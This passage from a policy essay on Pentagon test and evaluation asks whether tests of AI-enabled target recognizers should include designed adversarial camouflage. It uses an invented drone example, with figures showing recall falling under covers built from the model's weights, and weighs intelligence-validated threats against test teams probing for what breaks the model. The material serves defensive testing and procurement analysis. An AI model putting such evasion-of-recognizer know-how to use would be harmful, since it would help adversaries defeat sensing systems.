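An analyst cannot describe a particular pattern before it is designed, because no evidence of it exists yet, but can describe the general method from public sources. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described manipulating what an AI system senses as "a modern-day version of using camouflage" and cited a 2020 paper on patches that hide objects from aerial detection. The board's public report came out four months before the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI.

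A general method of attack includes both weak and strong attacks, so validating the method does not determine which attack to test against. In the earlier invented figures, covers designed from public facts alone left the drone's recall at 84 percent, while covers designed using the model's weights reduced it to 12 percent. If an analyst validated only "patterned covers", the testers would have to design the cover themselves, within limits on time, skill and knowledge that the analyst considers realistic for the opponent.

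Assessing the method early would also solve most of the timing problem. Analysts could approve those limits a year before the test, and engineers could start designing when the finished recognizer arrived. If the recognizer arrived only 60 days before the test, the engineers might still run short of time, but they would no longer have to wait for an enemy to act.

Current practice is often slower. The Defense Science Board found that programs base their requirements on threat assessments that no longer match the threats in operational tests, which often come years later. It also found that an accurate representation of an enemy system can take years to build. It recommended that the executives in charge of groups of programs fund teams that know both the intelligence and the American systems under development, and that these teams assess threats continuously. For the drone, such a team could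 include both someone who knows what fools the recognizer and someone who knows what the opponent can make.

However, the Board was less worried about systems like the drone. It judged current test processes "generally adequate" for software that recognizes major combat equipment, because such equipment and the sensors that observe it change fairly slowly. It contrasted this with roadside bombs, against which American forces sometimes needed new countermeasures within days or hours.

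A missile launcher's crew can change the cloth on top of it in an afternoon, even if the launcher itself looks the same for 20 years. An enemy that learns which cloth works has good reason to switch to it. The Board's judgment is reasonable for an enemy that leaves its vehicles unchanged or uses familiar decoys. Once the enemy starts designing covers, the drone is more like the equipment that troops used against roadside bombs.

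### Whether unvalidated attacks can count

Some official guidance is evidence against the last step in the argument, that an attack without validation stays out of the tests that matter. The Department of Defense guidebook allows an Air Force program's analyst to write an assessment of enemy cyber threats that is not finished intelligence, and lists it among the products that support a test master plan. The guidebook says unvalidated threat reports of this general kind are often "preferable to no threat Intel at all".

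An attack can also reach the final evaluation without appearing in the operational test. The Department of Defense survivability manual requires operational testers to use data from live fire events when judging how well a system performs its mission. It also calls for cooperative testing before each acquisition decision, while whether adversarial testing is needed depends on how the service buys the system. If engineers defeat the recognizer with a cover in a cooperative test, the result can therefore go into the report that the milestone decision authority reads.

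The manual's freedom of exploration would be the most direct way to add an attack that nobody planned, but it covers only cyber tests. For radio and radar tests, the manual gives teams a narrower freedom to build a representative electromagnetic environment. A team that wanted to try a new cloth pattern on the drone could not cite either provision.

A program manager could also accept the cooperative result but play it down by pointing out that the testers had help from the developers, which no enemy had. The official who reads the report may find that persuasive. The rules allow the evidence, so the weakness is in how people use it.

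| Statement | In the public rules | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests portray validated threats | True as a minimum, false as a limit | Mostly true |
| Validation needs evidence of equipment, doctrine or programs | False | Plausible, with little public evidence |
| A designed attack leaves no evidence beforehand | No rule involved | True of one pattern, false of the method |
| Analysts cannot validate it in time | No rule involved | True of one pattern, avoidable for the method |
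| Unvalidated attacks stay out of the tests that count | False | Probably common for attacks on sensors |

The argument therefore fails as an account of what the rules require. It does better as a prediction about a busy program. Suppose a designed cover has a 20 percent chance of getting into the test through each of four routes: the threat steering group, the risk assessment, the live fire requirement and a cooperative test. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be:

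1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%

But many of the same people are involved in all four routes. If none of them knows that engineers can design a pattern to fool a recognizer, the cover will probably not get in by any route. The true chance is therefore closer to 20 percent than to 59.

Threats can also be left out of tests for reasons other than validation. Inside Defense reports that Robert Behler, a former head of the operational test office, found that several Pentagon laboratories had threat-representative systems for space testing that test agencies and program offices were not using. According to Defense Daily, the office's report for fiscal 2022 named realistic and emerging threats as the biggest challenge in testing missile defenses. In the earlier dispute over missile decoys, the intelligence agencies expected better decoys than the testers flew. In these cases, people already recognized the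 threat, or at least had the equipment to imitate it, and looser validation would not have been enough.

### The case for an intelligence baseline

Starting from intelligence is still reasonable despite these weaknesses. Without it, testers and program managers would have to argue over every enemy from scratch, and program managers would have the advantage because they usually control the money.

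Cost is the most obvious reason. Lin recalls that the United States built more forces than the actual threat warranted when it lacked good knowledge of how many missiles its enemy had. A test against an imaginary enemy can cause the same kind of waste on a smaller scale. Suppose a heat sensor that defeats patterned covers costs $40,000 per drone and the service is buying 500 drones, or $20 million in total. If the covers would otherwise cause $200 million in losses, the sensor is worth buying when the chance that the enemy uses covers is above 10 percent. Analysts can probably judge whether the chance is above 10 percent, even though they may be unable to say whether it is 25 or 60 percent.

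Intelligence also helps keep testers from inventing an unbeatable enemy. A team with unlimited resources will defeat the drone and any competing drone, so the result would be true but useless. Analysts who study the opponent are better placed to limit the team's resources than the team itself or the program manager.

A common baseline threat makes it easier to compare programs. If two companies' drones face attackers of different strength, nobody can tell from the results which drone is better. In work on cyber testing at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Hwang (2015) recommends defining measures of risk and security in terms of the threats relevant to the mission, and developing test tools that programs can reuse.

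Flying both drones over the same cover could make the comparison badly unfair, because a cover designed against the first company's recognizer will probably work better on that recognizer than on the other. The two tests need a new cover for each drone, but the same attacker's budget and starting knowledge. These shared assumptions are still an intelligence baseline, but they describe the opponent's means and leave the choice of attack to the test team.

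Testing against a realistic enemy also makes a bad result harder to dismiss. DOT&E calls realistic operational conditions "the cornerstone of defensible T&E". If the drone fails against decoys that analysts have validated, its program manager cannot easily say that no enemy would use them. If it fails against a cover that the testers thought of themselves, the manager will raise that objection first. Testers can make such a result more defensible by getting analysts to agree to the team's budget and access before anyone knows whether the cover works.

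A validated assessment can also make the test harder. According to DOT&E, the widespread assumption that space systems would operate without enemy interference limited their testing. The guidance therefore requires validated assessments of actual threats, and it doesn't let a program leave out a threat merely because the satellite wasn't designed to withstand it. A similar rule for AI-enabled systems would stop the drone's manager from arguing that patterned covers were never in the requirements.

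Relying on intelligence risks making known enemy behavior the highest standard. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Test & Evaluation*, a scale for rating cybersecurity programs, places emulation of adversaries above ordinary vulnerability and penetration testing. This makes sense for networks, where defenders have studied many real intrusions and can copy them. Testers of military recognizers have far fewer documented attacks to copy. A team that emulated only documented behavior would hang nets over the launchers, and might learn less than a team that looked for whatever broke the model.

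### When nearly every system fails

Another problem with a worst-case test is that almost nothing may pass it, since adaptive attacks beat most of the defenses in the experiments described earlier. If 19 of 20 recognizers fail, an official who sees only "fail" cannot choose among the 19. Requiring recognizers to pass before fielding would rule out most AI-enabled ones, including some that would help troops a good deal.

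Reporting how much effort it takes to make a system fail, as proposed earlier, would help the official choose. Suppose two recognizers both fail the worst-case test because an attacker can push their recall below 80 percent. One engineer can do this to the first recognizer in a week, while the second takes five engineers 13 weeks. The official would have good reason to prefer the second, because defeating it takes the enemy 65 times as much labor.

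Some existing rules already favor this kind of answer. Under the Department of Defense survivability manual, testers identify the conditions under which a system can still operate "at a stated likelihood of success". For electronic warfare, they report how strong the jamming must be, relative to the signal, before it harms the receiver. This lets them treat a radio as useful even though a sufficiently powerful jammer can block it.

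Officials also need to compare the drone with what troops would use without it. Suppose the current method, in which analysts search satellite pictures by eye, finds 50 percent of launchers whatever is covering them. The drone finds 82 percent of launchers under nets and 12 percent under designed covers. If *q* is the share of launchers under designed covers and the rest are under nets, then:

drone's recall = 82 − 70*q* percent

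The drone finds more launchers than the current method as long as *q* is below about 46 percent. An official could therefore have good reason to field a drone that did terribly in the worst-case test. But the official would still need the 12 percent figure from that test to work out the value of *q* at which the drone stops being an improvement.

An enemy that learns the covers work will put them on more than 46 percent of its launchers. The same calculation is therefore also a reason to keep the satellite analysts when the drone arrives. If they continue to check a sample of areas, they will find launchers that the drone has missed, and the service will learn that the enemy has changed its methods. If the service relied on the drone alone, it would see only that fewer launchers were being reported, and could mistake that for good news.

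Other safeguards may help. The Defense Science Board recommends that AI systems warn their operators, as far as possible, when they receive data unlike any they were trained on. DoD's AI manual asks test organizations to support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers would have to attack the warning system as well, because an enemy could look for a cover that hides the launcher without triggering a warning.

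The Defense Science Board also provides the closest thing to an official procedure for using such a result. When an enemy's capabilities grow beyond those a program planned for, the Board wants a formal risk assessment, after which the department either accepts the risk or plans an upgrade. The Board was writing about threats that develop during a program, but the same choice would suit a weakness that testers find before an enemy does. The official who accepts the risk for the drone should have to record both the 12 percent and the 46 percent. A commander who later loses a drone over enemy territory would then know what the enemy may have gained and when to stop relying on the remaining drones.
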